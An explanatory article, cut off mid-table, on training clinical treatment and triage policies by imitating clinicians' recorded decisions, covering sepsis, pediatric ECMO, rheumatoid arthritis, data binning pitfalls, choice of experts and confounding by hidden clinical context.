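# Clinical treatment and triage policies learned by imitating clinicians: how they fail and what must be shown before use

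## What it means to learn a clinical policy by imitation

Behavior cloning trains a computer model to make decisions by fitting it to decisions people made in the past. In medicine, those decisions come from hospital records, which contain patients' measurements and the treatments clinicians gave them. For a new patient, the fitted model can output the treatment that clinicians in that hospital would probably have chosen. The same method applies to triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. Researchers have applied behavior cloning to records of patients with sepsis, patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and children on heart and lung support.

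### One patient with low blood pressure

A 70-year-old woman is in intensive care with sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Her mean arterial blood pressure has fallen to 58 millimetres of mercury. Her clinicians can give fluid into a vein to fill the circulation, start a vasopressor (a drug that narrows the blood vessels to raise the pressure), do both, or wait. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an analysis of accountability and safety, describes the traditional sequence: clinicians aim for a mean pressure above 65, give fluid until it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight), and start a vasopressor if the shock persists. It also notes that a single pressure target no longer seems right for every patient and that the balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed, so competent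 clinicians will treat this woman differently from one another.

A care pathway is the usual sequence of assessments, decisions and treatments for a condition in a given hospital. For low blood pressure in sepsis, it includes which drugs are given, how often nurses measure lactate, and when ward staff call the intensive care team. Two hospitals can follow the same guideline and still have different pathways.

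The state is the recorded summary of the patient at a decision point. For this woman, it might include her age, blood pressure, heart rate, last lactate result and the fluid she has had so far. The action is the treatment the clinician chose, such as half a litre of fluid and no vasopressor. A policy is a rule that maps what is known about a patient to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The clinician policy, called the behavior policy in the technical literature, is the unwritten pattern of decisions that generated the records, usually made by many people.

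A state holds much less information than a clinician can take in at the bedside. In *Medical world models*, a review of models that simulate the course of illness, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that clinical observations only partially measure the patient's condition. Hidden context is information that shaped the clinician's decision but is missing from the state.

Patients also change over time, so a hospital stay is a chain of states and actions. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, worked with 78 such chains from children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, a machine that supports a failing heart or failing lungs. Each state is a list of 48 values for one hour. An action raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of four treatment variables, so there are 81 possible actions. The researchers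 assume that the current state sums up all the history that matters (a first-order Markov assumption), although a clinician's choice could depend on everything since admission. Under this assumption, each chain can be split into separate examples, each with one state and one action.

### The behavior cloning objective

Behavior cloning is supervised learning, the kind of machine learning in which a model learns to reproduce known answers. Here the known answer is the action that the clinician took. Write sᵢ for the state at the i-th recorded decision, aᵢ for the action, and π(a | s) for the probability that a policy π gives to action a in state s. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

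log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ)

This sum is the log-likelihood of the recorded actions. It is high when the policy gives high probability to what clinicians did. The policy the search finds is the cloned policy.

Suppose the records contain 100 patients in the same state as the woman above, of whom 80 received fluids and 20 a vasopressor. If a policy gives fluids with probability p, the log-likelihood is 80 log p + 20 log(1 − p), which peaks where 80/p = 20/(1 − p), at p = 0.8. In natural logarithms, it is about −50 at p = 0.8, −64 at p = 0.95 and −69 at an even split. A policy that always gave fluids would score minus infinity, because it would assign zero probability to the 20 vasopressor treatments. The policy with the highest likelihood therefore reproduces the clinicians' split exactly, whatever the reason for that split.

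When a learned policy gives fluids a probability of 0.8 and a vasopressor 0.2, there are two obvious ways to choose a treatment from those probabilities. Suppose clinicians would give fluids to 80 of the next 100 such patients and a vasopressor to the other 20, as before. A policy that always picks the most common action gives all 100 fluids, so it agrees with clinicians in 80 cases, but none of the patients gets a vasopressor. A policy that samples in proportion gives about 80 patients fluids and about 20 a vasopressor, so the hospital's totals look unchanged. But it picks those patients at random, so on average only 4 of the 20 whom clinicians would have put on a vasopressor get one, 16 of the other 80 get one instead, and agreement falls to 68 in 100.

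How much this matters depends on why the clinicians split, which the counts don't show. If the 20 patients had weak hearts that tolerate fluid badly, and the state did not include heart function, then the policy that picks the most common action gives the wrong treatment to all 20, and the policy that samples gives it to about 32 patients. If the split only reflected which doctor was on duty, and both treatments work about equally well, then neither policy does any harm.

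Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, propose a range of policies between these two. Their method keeps the k most common actions in each state and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 1 it always recommends the most common action, and with k equal to the number of actions it returns the clinicians' own proportions. If clinicians had chosen three treatments 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, k = 2 would drop the rarest and give the others probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22. For k above 1, the clinician chooses from the short list using the probabilities as a guide, rather than leaving the choice to chance. Matsson and colleagues intend the approach to match what most clinicians do and reduce unwarranted differences between doctors. It does reduce differences, but counts like those in the example cannot show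 whether the differences were unwarranted.

Clinicians are hard to predict. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), a study of sepsis records, found a low correlation between the doses a cloned policy predicted and the doses patients received, and the correlation was lower for fluids than for vasopressors. The study suggests that fluid doses may depend more on the individual clinician than vasopressor doses do, and that a range of doses may work about equally well for a given patient. A decision tree that Matsson and colleagues trained on sepsis data with 25 combinations of dose bands appeared to do better, scoring 87 on a scale of ranking ability where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The two findings are compatible because ranking coarse bands is easier than predicting the right dose.

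High agreement with clinicians can be misleading. In the ECMO data, most variables stay the same from one hour to the next, so a model that always outputs "same" looks accurate but misses every adjustment. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) argues that in septic shock, most decisions fall in stable, routine states where any reasonable action leads to a similar result, and a minority are pivotal. The log-likelihood above gives every decision the same weight, so a cloned policy can match clinicians nearly all the time and still fail in the few hours that decide whether the patient recovers.

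### Predicting an outcome, copying a decision, choosing a treatment

The example has left out deaths because cloning does not use them. Suppose that 16 of the 80 patients given fluids died, as did 8 of the 20 given a vasopressor (these numbers are invented). A model that predicts outcomes would put the risk of death in this state at 24%, but would not show which treatment to use. A cloned policy would output 80% fluids and 20% vasopressor, even if all 80 patients given fluids had died.

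Choosing the treatment that improves the outcome requires an estimate of how the same patients would have fared with fluids versus a vasopressor. The death rates of 20% and 40% do not provide this estimate, because clinicians may have kept the vasopressor for the sickest patients.

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, puts the difference between copying and choosing into two formulas. Let X stand for the patient's characteristics, T for the treatment and U for utility, a number that expresses how good the result is for the patient, with side effects counted as well as survival. Solving what Weisenthal calls the treatment problem means finding

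π* = arg max over π of the expected value of U(T, X) under π

The expectation concerns what would happen if the policy really assigned the treatments, which is the kind of quantity that a randomized trial estimates. Imitation means finding

π̂ = arg min over π of KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the clinician policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. When the divergence is averaged over the actions clinicians took, minimizing it is the same as maximizing their likelihood, so this is the cloning objective again. U appears in the first formula and is absent from the second.

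Weisenthal illustrates the gap with statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. If a medical community prescribes them based on cholesterol level alone, a model that imitates this community will do the same, and it will not learn from patients' heart attacks or side effects.

A policy that copies clinicians' decisions should inherit some of their benefit, because clinicians are trying to help their patients and many of their habits rest on trials. Weisenthal accepts that imitation can reflect evidence when the people imitated used evidence. But nothing in the training checks whether their decisions helped patients, and if a medical community does not know how to treat a disease, a model cannot learn how by imitating it. *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (2024) raises the same objection from an engineering perspective, noting that behavior cloning has predicted clinicians'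 actions in sepsis accurately without explicitly accounting for the cases that ended badly.

In practice, the three tasks are easily confused. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* separates forecasting how much fluid patients will require from estimating how they will respond to fluid and from learning a treatment policy. One early forecasting model in the review used first-day data from 3,014 intensive care patients on vasopressors to predict their fluid needs on the second day, with 77.8% accuracy. But hospital records show the fluid that staff gave, so a forecast of "requirements" from such data comes close to copying clinicians' habits, even though it looks like a prediction about the patient.

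Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, argue that current models cannot tell reversible sepsis from sepsis that is part of dying. Such models in effect predict death rather than identify the patients whom treatment would save. Recorded outcomes also reflect earlier decisions, including decisions to stop treatment.

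### Why imitate at all

Imitation has no term for benefit to the patient, but one reason to use it is that cloning needs only states and actions. The alternative needs a reward function, a formula that scores what happens to the patient so that the learning algorithm can rank courses of treatment. Survival is easy to count, but it leaves out disability, pain and what the patient wanted. Weisenthal points out that utility often varies between patients (one will accept a statin's side effects for a lower risk of stroke and another will not) and judges the full treatment problem essentially intractable in most cases. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues list the absence of an explicit reward signal among the difficulties of learning from ECMO records.

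A cloned policy also stays near accepted practice because it recommends what clinicians in that hospital already do. This makes strange recommendations less likely and easier to spot. Weisenthal, despite his criticism, grants that departing from standard practice can be problematic and that some imitation is important in medicine. The protection against strange recommendations depends on the support, meaning the states and actions for which the records contain enough examples. If the hospital has rarely treated a kind of patient, the model has to extrapolate, and its recommendations may not resemble any clinician's practice.

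Cloning also avoids experiments on patients during training, because it learns from decisions that clinicians have already made. Standard reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, which is harmless in chess but, according to the ECMO paper, ethically and practically impossible in a pediatric intensive care unit. Weisenthal likewise calls the main barrier to experiments ethical rather than logistical. Training by cloning does not show how patients would fare once clinicians began to follow the model.

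### Offline reinforcement learning and the AI Clinician

Offline reinforcement learning also works from past records, but it tries to learn a policy that improves a stated outcome. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known example, the AI Clinician, in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the developers trained the system on 17,083 intensive care patients from a public Boston database. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. For each block, the system suggests a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The reward was 100 points for survival and minus 100 for death. The algorithm searched for the actions with the highest expected total reward among those that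 clinicians had taken reasonably often. On average, the resulting policy called for less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given. The developers estimated that it would do better than the clinicians, and in a second database mortality was lowest where clinicians had given doses close to the suggested ones. Both results come from past records, in which no clinician was following the system's advice.

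Much of the evidence on learned treatment policies concerns the AI Clinician and similar reinforcement learning systems. Some of their faults also affect cloned policies, because both depend on the same records and the same choice of states and actions. Faults in the reward or in the search for a better policy affect only reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning systems often include a cloned policy as well. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), for example, a cloned policy estimates how likely clinicians were to take each action, and both the learning and the evaluation use those estimates. Weisenthal describes an algorithm that combines the two approaches by maximizing expected utility minus λ times the distance from the imitated policy. At λ = 0 imitation has no effect, and as λ grows the result approaches a clone. There is no agreed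 way to set λ.

### A triage level is also a decision

Emergency departments use triage scales to decide who can wait. With the five-level Emergency Severity Index, common in the United States, a nurse first checks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention (level 1), then whether the situation is high-risk or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress (level 2). The nurse sorts the remaining patients by how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans, they will probably need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4, none for level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a patient up from level 3 to level 2. With the Manchester Triage System, developed in Britain, nurses follow a flowchart for each complaint, and each of the five levels has a target waiting time.

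A recorded triage level is a nurse's decision, not an instrument reading like a temperature. The nurse looked at the patient, judged what might be wrong and what the department would have to do, and chose a level. Another nurse might have chosen differently. The choice also changes what happens next, because it sets how long the patient waits. The level is therefore an action in the sense used above, and a model trained to reproduce recorded levels is a cloned policy even if its makers describe it as predicting severity. Under-triage means assigning a patient less urgency than the condition warrants, and over-triage means assigning more. If the nurses in the records habitually under-triaged some group of patients, a model that reproduced their levels perfectly would under-triage that group too.

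## Turning records into examples to imitate

A triage record is already almost a training example. The nurse enters a level at a known time, and whatever staff had measured by then can serve as the state, although the level may be wrong. Treatment records take much more work. A stay in intensive care leaves thousands of entries at uneven intervals, such as a blood pressure every few minutes or every hour, a lactate result when somebody sent a sample, and a new infusion rate when a nurse turned up a pump. Cloning needs pairs of one state and one action, so developers have to decide when each decision happened, what the clinician knew at that moment, what counts as an action, and whose actions to use.

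Most developers first cut each stay into windows of equal length, which is called resampling or binning. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies that applied offline reinforcement learning to healthcare and found that 43 used resampled data. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one modelled the real gaps between decisions. The review covers reinforcement learning, but a cloned policy trained on the same prepared data learns from the same states and actions.

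### Window length and the meaning of a dose

Sepsis studies usually use four-hour windows, a choice that goes back to the AI Clinician. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* lists 13 sepsis studies, including the AI Clinician. Eleven used four-hour windows, and one of those also used one-hour windows.

The window length is part of the definition of an action. In the time-step study, the fluid part of the action is the total volume given during the window, sorted into no fluid or one of four dose bands. The limits of the bands grow with the window to represent the same average rate per hour. Suppose a nurse gives half a litre of fluid over 30 minutes, and the patient gets no other fluid that day. This treatment falls in the top band with one-hour windows, the third with two-hour windows, the second with four-hour windows, and the lowest with eight-hour windows.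 The model therefore has to learn a different action for the same treatment, depending on the window length. With four-hour windows, the second band covers both a rapid half-litre and a slow drip of the same volume, so a recommendation doesn't tell the clinician how fast to give the fluid, which they need to know.

For vasopressors, the action is the highest dose during the window, so ten minutes at a high dose followed by none counts the same as four hours at that dose.

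The study compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. It cloned the clinicians with a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar recorded states and counts what clinicians did in them. On the ranking scale where 50 is chance, the clones scored 77, 80, 81 and 78 for the four lengths when every dose combination had equal weight. When every decision had equal weight, all four scored about 95, because a few common combinations make up most of the decisions. These scores give little help in choosing a window, because each length is a different prediction problem and a model can score well on one that has lost the clinically important detail.

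The same study trained reinforcement learning policies on top of the clones. It concluded that policies with one-hour and two-hour windows were the most stable and performed best overall, but the differences were small. On test data with one-hour windows, the estimated values ranged from 93.3 to 97.6, compared with 94.1 for the clinicians, on a scale where 100 means every patient survives, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The study makes a reasonable case against using four-hour windows by default, but it does not identify a correct length for cloning.

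Window length also determines how many decisions a clinician appears to have made. If a nurse sets an insulin pump and leaves it for two hours, ten-minute windows turn that decision into 12 identical examples, each with full weight in the log-likelihood. A four-hour window may merge it with the next decision into an average rate that nobody chose. When a window contains no treatment, a doctor may have examined the patient and decided to wait, or nobody may have come. Both cases produce the example "no treatment", and a cloned policy learns to reproduce both.

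Developers must also choose which hours of a stay to include. The time-step study used data from up to 28 hours before the presumed onset of infection to 52 hours after it. The early hours are included only because those patients later met the criteria for sepsis, but clinicians at the bedside don't yet know which patients will. A policy trained on these hours has no examples of similar patients who never became septic, so its advice for them is an extrapolation.

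### A drug paired with the blood pressure it produced

The state should hold what the clinician could have known before acting. Time windows make this rule easy to break without noticing. Suppose the woman from the first section, whose mean arterial pressure fell to 58, had readings of 72, 70, 68 and 66 between 04:00 and 08:00. The reading of 58 came at 08:10, and a doctor started a vasopressor at 08:20. The next three readings, roughly an hour apart, were 70, 72 and 72.

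If a developer uses four-hour windows and takes both the state and the action from the 08:00 to 12:00 window, the average pressure is 68, because three of the four readings came after the drug had begun to work. The resulting example pairs a vasopressor with a pressure above the usual target of 65. This fault is called temporal misalignment. The average also hides the dangerous reading that prompted the treatment.

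The simple correction is to move the action by one step, so that the state comes from one window and the action from the next. The time-step study does this, citing Tang, Yao and colleagues' paper on the problem, *Off by a beat* (2025). The state then contains nothing measured after the treatment. For this patient, however, it still leaves out the reading of 58:

| How the example is built | Pressure in the state | Action |
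|---|---|---|
| State and action from the same four-hour window | 68 | Vasopressor started |
| State from the previous four-hour window | 69 | Vasopressor started |
| State from the previous one-hour window | 66 | Vasopressor started |
| State from the last reading before the drug | 58 | Vasopressor started |

After the correction, the reading of 58 is included in the next state's average, which is 68. In the prepared data, the doctor appears to have started a vasopressor at a pressure of 69, and the low reading that prompted the treatment appears after it. Frost and colleagues call this causal inversion, because the trigger for a treatment now looks like its result.

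To find out how often binning reverses the order of events, they examined the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin infusions from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. They looked for pairs in which a high glucose reading preceded an increase in insulin, or a low reading preceded a decrease or a stop. Clinicians reacted quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after high readings and 8 minutes after low ones. Even with the corrected pairing, binning reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider windows raised that percentage.

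The share is so high because a quick response usually falls in the same window as the reading that prompted it. If a glucose reading is equally likely to come at any point in a window, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour window 77% of the time (1 − 14/60) and the same four-hour window 94% of the time (1 − 14/240). The faster clinicians respond to an emergency, the more likely the corrected pairing is to lose the reason for their response.

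Temporal misalignment is mostly discussed as a problem for reinforcement learning, which also needs to know what happened after each action. It should harm plain cloning too, since cloning learns only which actions go with which states. Suppose that 100 patients reach a pressure of 58 early in a window and clinicians promptly give 80 of them a vasopressor. In 70 of the 80, the pressure recovers and the window average is 68. The other 10 do not respond and average 58, as do the 20 untreated patients. If the developer pairs states and actions from the same window, the data contain 30 examples with a pressure of 58, and only 10 of them include a vasopressor. A cloned policy would learn a 33% probability of giving a vasopressor at that pressure, although clinicians treated 80% of the patients who reached it. These numbers are invented, but the error goes in the same direction whenever a treatment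 works, because patients who respond are no longer recorded in the state in which clinicians treated them.

Testing the clone on held-out records would not reveal this error, because those records have the same faulty pairing. The error might even increase measured agreement with clinicians. A recent rise in blood pressure is a strong clue that someone has started a vasopressor. The model can use this clue in testing but not at the bedside, where nobody has acted yet. The same can happen in triage if the state includes blood results that came back after the nurse chose the triage level.

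### What resampling did in a simulated trial

Frost and colleagues also tested the consequences for treatment. They used the UVA/Padova simulator, which models glucose in people with type 1 diabetes and which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for some insulin systems. Their version had 30 virtual patients, with 18 used for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test. A separate algorithm stood in for the clinician. The researchers stopped its training at about 70 to 80% of its best performance, so that it was competent but left room for improvement. It adjusted the insulin infusion at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours.

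The researchers made four datasets from its decisions. One kept the original timing, one treated every ten minutes as a new decision, and two averaged the data over two or four hours. To avoid misalignment, they drew the observations in the averaged data from the preceding window. They trained a cloned policy and two kinds of offline reinforcement learning policy on each dataset, with 50 training runs for each combination. They then let the policies treat the test patients for up to 48 simulated hours.

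Every kind of policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. A simulated stay ended early if glucose fell below 0.6 or rose above 33.3 millimoles per litre, either of which would be a grave emergency in a real patient. This happened especially often under cloned policies, and in nearly every stay under those trained on averaged data.

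So resampling can badly damage a clone even after the developer has corrected the pairing. The trial doesn't show how much of the damage came from causal inversion, because averaging also smooths out dangerous readings and merges separate decisions. It may also exaggerate the damage. The policies received only glucose, infusion rate, time of day and recent carbohydrate, whereas a hospital record often contains other signs of the same deterioration. The simulated clinician also returned at random intervals, while real clinicians come back sooner when a patient is getting worse.

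The ten-minute dataset lost less information, but policies trained on it had learned from records in which the dose could be adjusted every ten minutes. When the next adjustment was two hours away, a dose suitable for ten minutes could stay in place far too long. These policies generally did better than those trained on averaged data and worse than those trained on the original timing.

The researchers' evaluation did not reveal the failure because it used the same distorted records as the training and repeated their errors. It was a form of off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used. For the reinforcement learning policies trained on averaged data, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its estimates were reasonably accurate on the original and ten-minute data.

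Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals between decisions. For cloning, this would mean recording the state at each decision and the time since the previous one. This is harder with hospital data than in the simulator, where every decision is known, including a decision to leave the infusion alone. A hospital record usually has no entry when a doctor reviews a patient and changes nothing. If developers keep only the recorded changes, the model can learn which change clinicians made but has no examples of them deciding against one. Developers would need other evidence that someone had reviewed the patient, such as a ward-round note or a nurse's hourly check, and that evidence is also incomplete.

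### Actions that nobody recorded

In sepsis data, the treatments at least appear in the record. The pediatric ECMO data introduced in the first section had no entries that said when staff intervened. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues therefore inferred the actions. They had records of 78 children from one Dallas hospital, averaging 215 hours each, or nearly 17,000 patient-hours. They averaged every measurement by the hour, and for each of four variables they compared one hour with the next. If x is the variable, t the hour and δ a threshold set by physicians, the rule is:

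- increase, if x at hour t + 1 minus x at hour t is greater than δ
- decrease, if the difference is less than −δ
- same, otherwise

The researchers call the four variables "knobs". Their thresholds are 25 mmHg for arterial oxygen pressure, 5 mmHg for arterial carbon dioxide pressure, 5% for oxygen saturation, and 10% for FiO₂, the percentage of oxygen in the gas supplied. If a child's arterial oxygen pressure rises from 50 to 100 mmHg, the researchers infer that a clinician acted to raise it.

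Only FiO₂ is a machine setting. The other three are measurements of the child's blood. Clinicians influence them by changing the flow of blood or gas through the circuit, but they can also change because of a blocked breathing tube, a recovering lung, a fever or a change of position. The paper does not test how often its labels correspond to real interventions, so the concerns that follow are based on an analysis of its definitions, not on its findings.

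If a child's oxygen saturation falls from 95% to 88% because of a mucus plug, the rule labels that hour "decrease saturation", as if a clinician had chosen it. A model trained on such labels may predict these falls correctly, but its output would then be a forecast of deterioration presented as the action a clinician would take. The rule can also miss actions that clinicians did take. If a nurse sees the saturation start to drop and raises the gas flow in time to hold it steady, the rule labels the hour "same" and so omits the successful intervention.

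Some changes are also predictable even if no clinician acts. An unusually high oxygen reading tends to be followed by a lower one because extreme values seldom last. The state includes the current value and its change since the previous hour, so a model can use this pattern to predict "decrease". The state also includes the circuit's flow readings. If a clinician raises the flow in one hour and arterial oxygen climbs in the next, the state already contains the clinician's decision, and the label records its effect. A model that predicts this label has learned how the child's body responds to treatment, not how clinicians choose it.

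Hourly averaging also distorts FiO₂, even though it is a true setting. Suppose a clinician raises it from 40% to 52% at half past the hour. The averages for the three hours around the change are 40%, 46% and 52%. Neither 6-point step exceeds the threshold of 10, so the rule records no action. It records a 12-point change only if the clinician makes it in the first or last ten minutes of the hour.

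Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues trained their models on 77 children, predicted the labels for the remaining one, and repeated this until each of the 78 had been left out. This is a sound way to use a small dataset, and it prevents a model from scoring well by recognizing hours from a child in its training data. TabPFN, a model pretrained on many artificial tables, did better than the two older methods on most measures and gave more trustworthy probabilities. The held-out labels came from the same rule as the training labels, so a high score shows that a model can predict the labels for a new child from the same hospital, but not that the labels are decisions.

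Different teams may reach the same oxygen level with different equipment settings, and defining actions by their effects would give them all the same label. Such labels work only if staff caused the change. Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues later switched to four variables "directly controllable by clinicians" in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026): the blood flow and oxygen flow of the ECMO circuit, and the oxygen concentrations of the circuit and the ventilator. One could check the earlier labels by counting how often they record an action in hours when no setting changed, and how often a setting changed without producing a label.

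### When the usual decision is to change nothing

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues split the prediction in two to keep the frequent "same" label from dominating the others in the ECMO data. One model estimates whether a variable will change, and another, trained only on the hours with a change, estimates the direction.

Matsson and colleagues use a similar split for rheumatoid arthritis, where patients often stay on the same drug for years. When they fitted an ordinary decision tree to the records, the previous drug dominated the tree, which repeated many of the same rules in a separate branch for each drug. They replaced it with two trees. One estimates the probability s that the patient switches drugs, and the other estimates the probability q of each new drug, given a switch. The probability of staying on the current drug is 1 − s, and the probability of moving to a particular new drug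 is s × q.

Splitting the prediction makes the model more accurate and easier to read, but it does not determine which action to recommend. Suppose that clinicians switch drugs for 60% of patients in a given state, and that 60% of those who switch get drug B and the rest get drug C. The probabilities are then 40% for no change, 36% for B and 24% for C. A policy that picks the most common action would leave every patient in that state on the current drug, although clinicians would switch most of them. Because the switching tree is separate, developers can adjust the probability of switching without altering the choice of drug. How far to adjust it is a clinical judgment that cannot be derived from the records.

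A similar loss occurs when a model predicts several treatments separately. If half the doctors in a unit treat low blood pressure with plenty of fluid and no vasopressor, and the other half with a vasopressor and little fluid, a model that predicts the two treatments independently gives each a probability of one half. A policy that samples from these probabilities gives a quarter of patients both treatments in full and another quarter almost nothing, although no doctor in the unit does either. The ECMO model predicts its four knobs separately to avoid learning all 81 combinations, so it can fail in the same way.

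### Orders for tests

A model can also learn to order tests in the same way it learns to choose treatments. In *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning*, Knecht, Zink and colleagues (2025) treat a patient's care as one sequence in which each action, including an order for a blood test or a scan, can reveal new information and lead to the next action. They train a transformer, the neural network behind large language models, to predict what a clinician will do next from everything recorded so far. Their preliminary results come from emergency department records at the University of California, San Francisco.

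A model of this kind can suggest the next order, such as a lactate test for a patient who has just had blood cultures. Orders have timestamps, which makes them cleaner labels than changes in a child's oxygen level. But habit also plays a large part in ordering. If a department sends a standard set of blood tests for every patient with chest pain, the clone will recommend the whole set, and it cannot learn from its training which of the tests anyone needed. Every order also affects later states, because a result exists only for patients whose clinician asked for the test.

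### Whose decisions to copy

By default, a developer uses every recorded decision as an example. Matsson and colleagues defend this choice on the assumption that many practitioners contributed to the data. The most common treatment for a given patient's state then reflects their collective judgment, and one doctor's odd habits have little effect.

This works only if the majority is right more often than the individual clinician, which is plausible when mistakes are idiosyncratic but wrong when a whole department shares a habit. The patients within each group must also be alike in every way that matters to the decision. Matsson and colleagues note that if the state captures everything that affects both treatment and outcome, the remaining variation in treatment within a sufficiently fine group reflects differences between clinicians. If the state omits such a factor, the rarer treatment may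 have been right for the patients who got it.

Copying every clinician's decisions gives more weight to clinicians who treat more patients. Suppose two doctors each treat 30 patients in the same clinical state and always choose fluids, while eight colleagues each treat 5 such patients and always choose a vasopressor. Fluids are then the most common choice in the records, by 60 decisions to 40, although eight of the ten doctors chose a vasopressor. Developers could weight each doctor equally, but only if the records identify who made each decision. In a teaching hospital, the name on an order may belong to a junior doctor who was following a consultant's instructions.

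Another approach is to learn the different styles of practice in the records separately. Ejilemele (2025), in *Modeling Diverse Treatment Policies from Observational Health Data*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that imitation methods commonly assume a single expert, an assumption that hospital records violate. The thesis develops a method that groups treatment sequences by inferred style and is meant to work even when the number of kinds of expert is unknown. It predicted the next action better than the methods it was compared with, both on simulated data and on real intensive care records from the MIMIC database. Ejilemele could check the inferred styles against true ones only in the simulation. For the real records, the evidence that the groups are clinically meaningful comes from inspecting plots.

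This approach works only if the differences between groups come from the clinicians. Suppose the same doctors give less fluid to patients with weak hearts, and the state does not include heart function. The method may then find a "low-fluid expert" who does not exist. If someone chose that style for the whole unit, patients with healthy hearts would get too little fluid.

A hospital could also select its experts in advance, for example by using only the decisions of senior intensive care specialists. This assumes that senior specialists make better decisions for the patients in question. It also reduces the support, since a handful of specialists may have treated few patients of any one kind. Their patients may also differ from those of other clinicians. If juniors call a specialist only when a case is difficult, the selected records contain few routine cases, and the clone has to extrapolate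 to those from the difficult ones.

Knecht and colleagues propose a method that estimates how a patient would have fared under each available clinician, then imitates the decisions of the clinician with the best expected outcome for that type of patient. Because there are few records per clinician, they first train the behavior model on all the clinicians' decisions and then adjust it towards the chosen clinician's. The imitation itself is still cloning, because the model learns the chosen clinician's actions whether or not each one helped.

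Raw death rates are a poor guide to which clinician is best. Suppose Dr A treats 900 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, of whom 2% and 30% die. Dr B treats 500 of each, of whom 1% and 24% die. Dr B does better with both kinds of patient, yet 12.5% of Dr B's patients die, against 4.8% of Dr A's. Comparing patients of the same severity corrects this, provided the record includes severity. Knecht and colleagues state the assumption required, which is that patients with the same recorded history are assigned to clinicians at random. A rota that assigns patients by time of arrival comes close to this. The assumption fails if a charge nurse sees a grey, sweating patient and calls the most experienced doctor without recording why, because the patient's appearance affects the choice of doctor and is also related to the chance of survival.

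They also assume that there are enough records for each clinician, because with too few, chance alone can make someone look outstanding. If 20 doctors each treat 100 patients and all have a true death rate of 10%, the luckiest will on average lose only about 5. A developer who copied that doctor would be copying an average one. Looking for the best doctor for each type of patient makes the problem worse, because it divides the same records into smaller groups.

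Even if the right doctor is chosen to imitate, the model might not achieve that doctor's results. Those results may come from skill at placing a breathing tube, explaining a plan clearly, or noticing a change in a patient's breathing before the monitor shows it, but the model learns only the orders that followed. Knecht and colleagues also concentrate on settings where one clinician is responsible from assignment until the outcome. This fits an emergency department visit better than a two-week stay in intensive care, where several consultants and dozens of nurses treat the patient in turn.

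## Confounding by clinical context in patient records

Even a record with perfect timing would leave out many of the reasons for a decision. For example, the doctor treating the woman with sepsis and low blood pressure from the first section might have chosen a treatment for reasons not included in the state.

She might have agreed with her family and doctors that her care should aim at comfort rather than survival, so the doctor treated her pain and breathlessness but not her blood pressure. She might have looked grey and drowsy, with cold, mottled skin, and the doctor might have started the drug before the monitor showed anything alarming. A surgeon might have been about to drain the abscess behind the infection, so the doctor gave just enough fluid to get her to the operating theatre. The intensive care unit might have been full, and if the hospital allowed vasopressors only there, she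 would have had another litre of fluid instead. Or she might have refused the line into a large vein through which the drug usually runs, in which case the record shows a different treatment from the one the doctor thought best.

A model that sees only the state averages over all these situations. If c stands for the hidden context, the probability that a cloned policy learns for action a in state s is

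π(a | s) = Σ P(c | s) × P(a | s, c), summed over every context c

The probabilities a clone learns for a state depend on how common each context is among patients in that state and on what clinicians do when they know the context. Only the second factor reflects clinicians' medical judgment. If the mix of contexts differs between two states, the clone learns different probabilities for them, even if clinicians would treat patients with the same context identically in both states.

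Confounding by clinical context occurs when hidden context affects both the treatment decision and the patient's outcome. Comfort care is the clearest example, because clinicians withhold treatment from patients who are likely to die anyway. A shortage of intensive care beds does not confound a comparison between treatments if it affects patients only by changing their treatment. But a policy trained to imitate clinicians still learns decisions caused by the shortage as if they were based on the patients' condition.

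### How comfort care reverses a rule

Lactate can build up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen or for other reasons, and a very high level in sepsis indicates severe illness. The table gives invented numbers for two groups of 100 patients, all with low blood pressure.

| | Moderate lactate | Very high lactate |
|---|---|---|
| On comfort care, no vasopressor | 40 | 70 |
| Wanting full treatment | 60 | 30 |
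| Wanting full treatment and given a vasopressor | 54 (90%) | 29 (97%) |
| Probability of a vasopressor that the clone learns | 54% | 29% |

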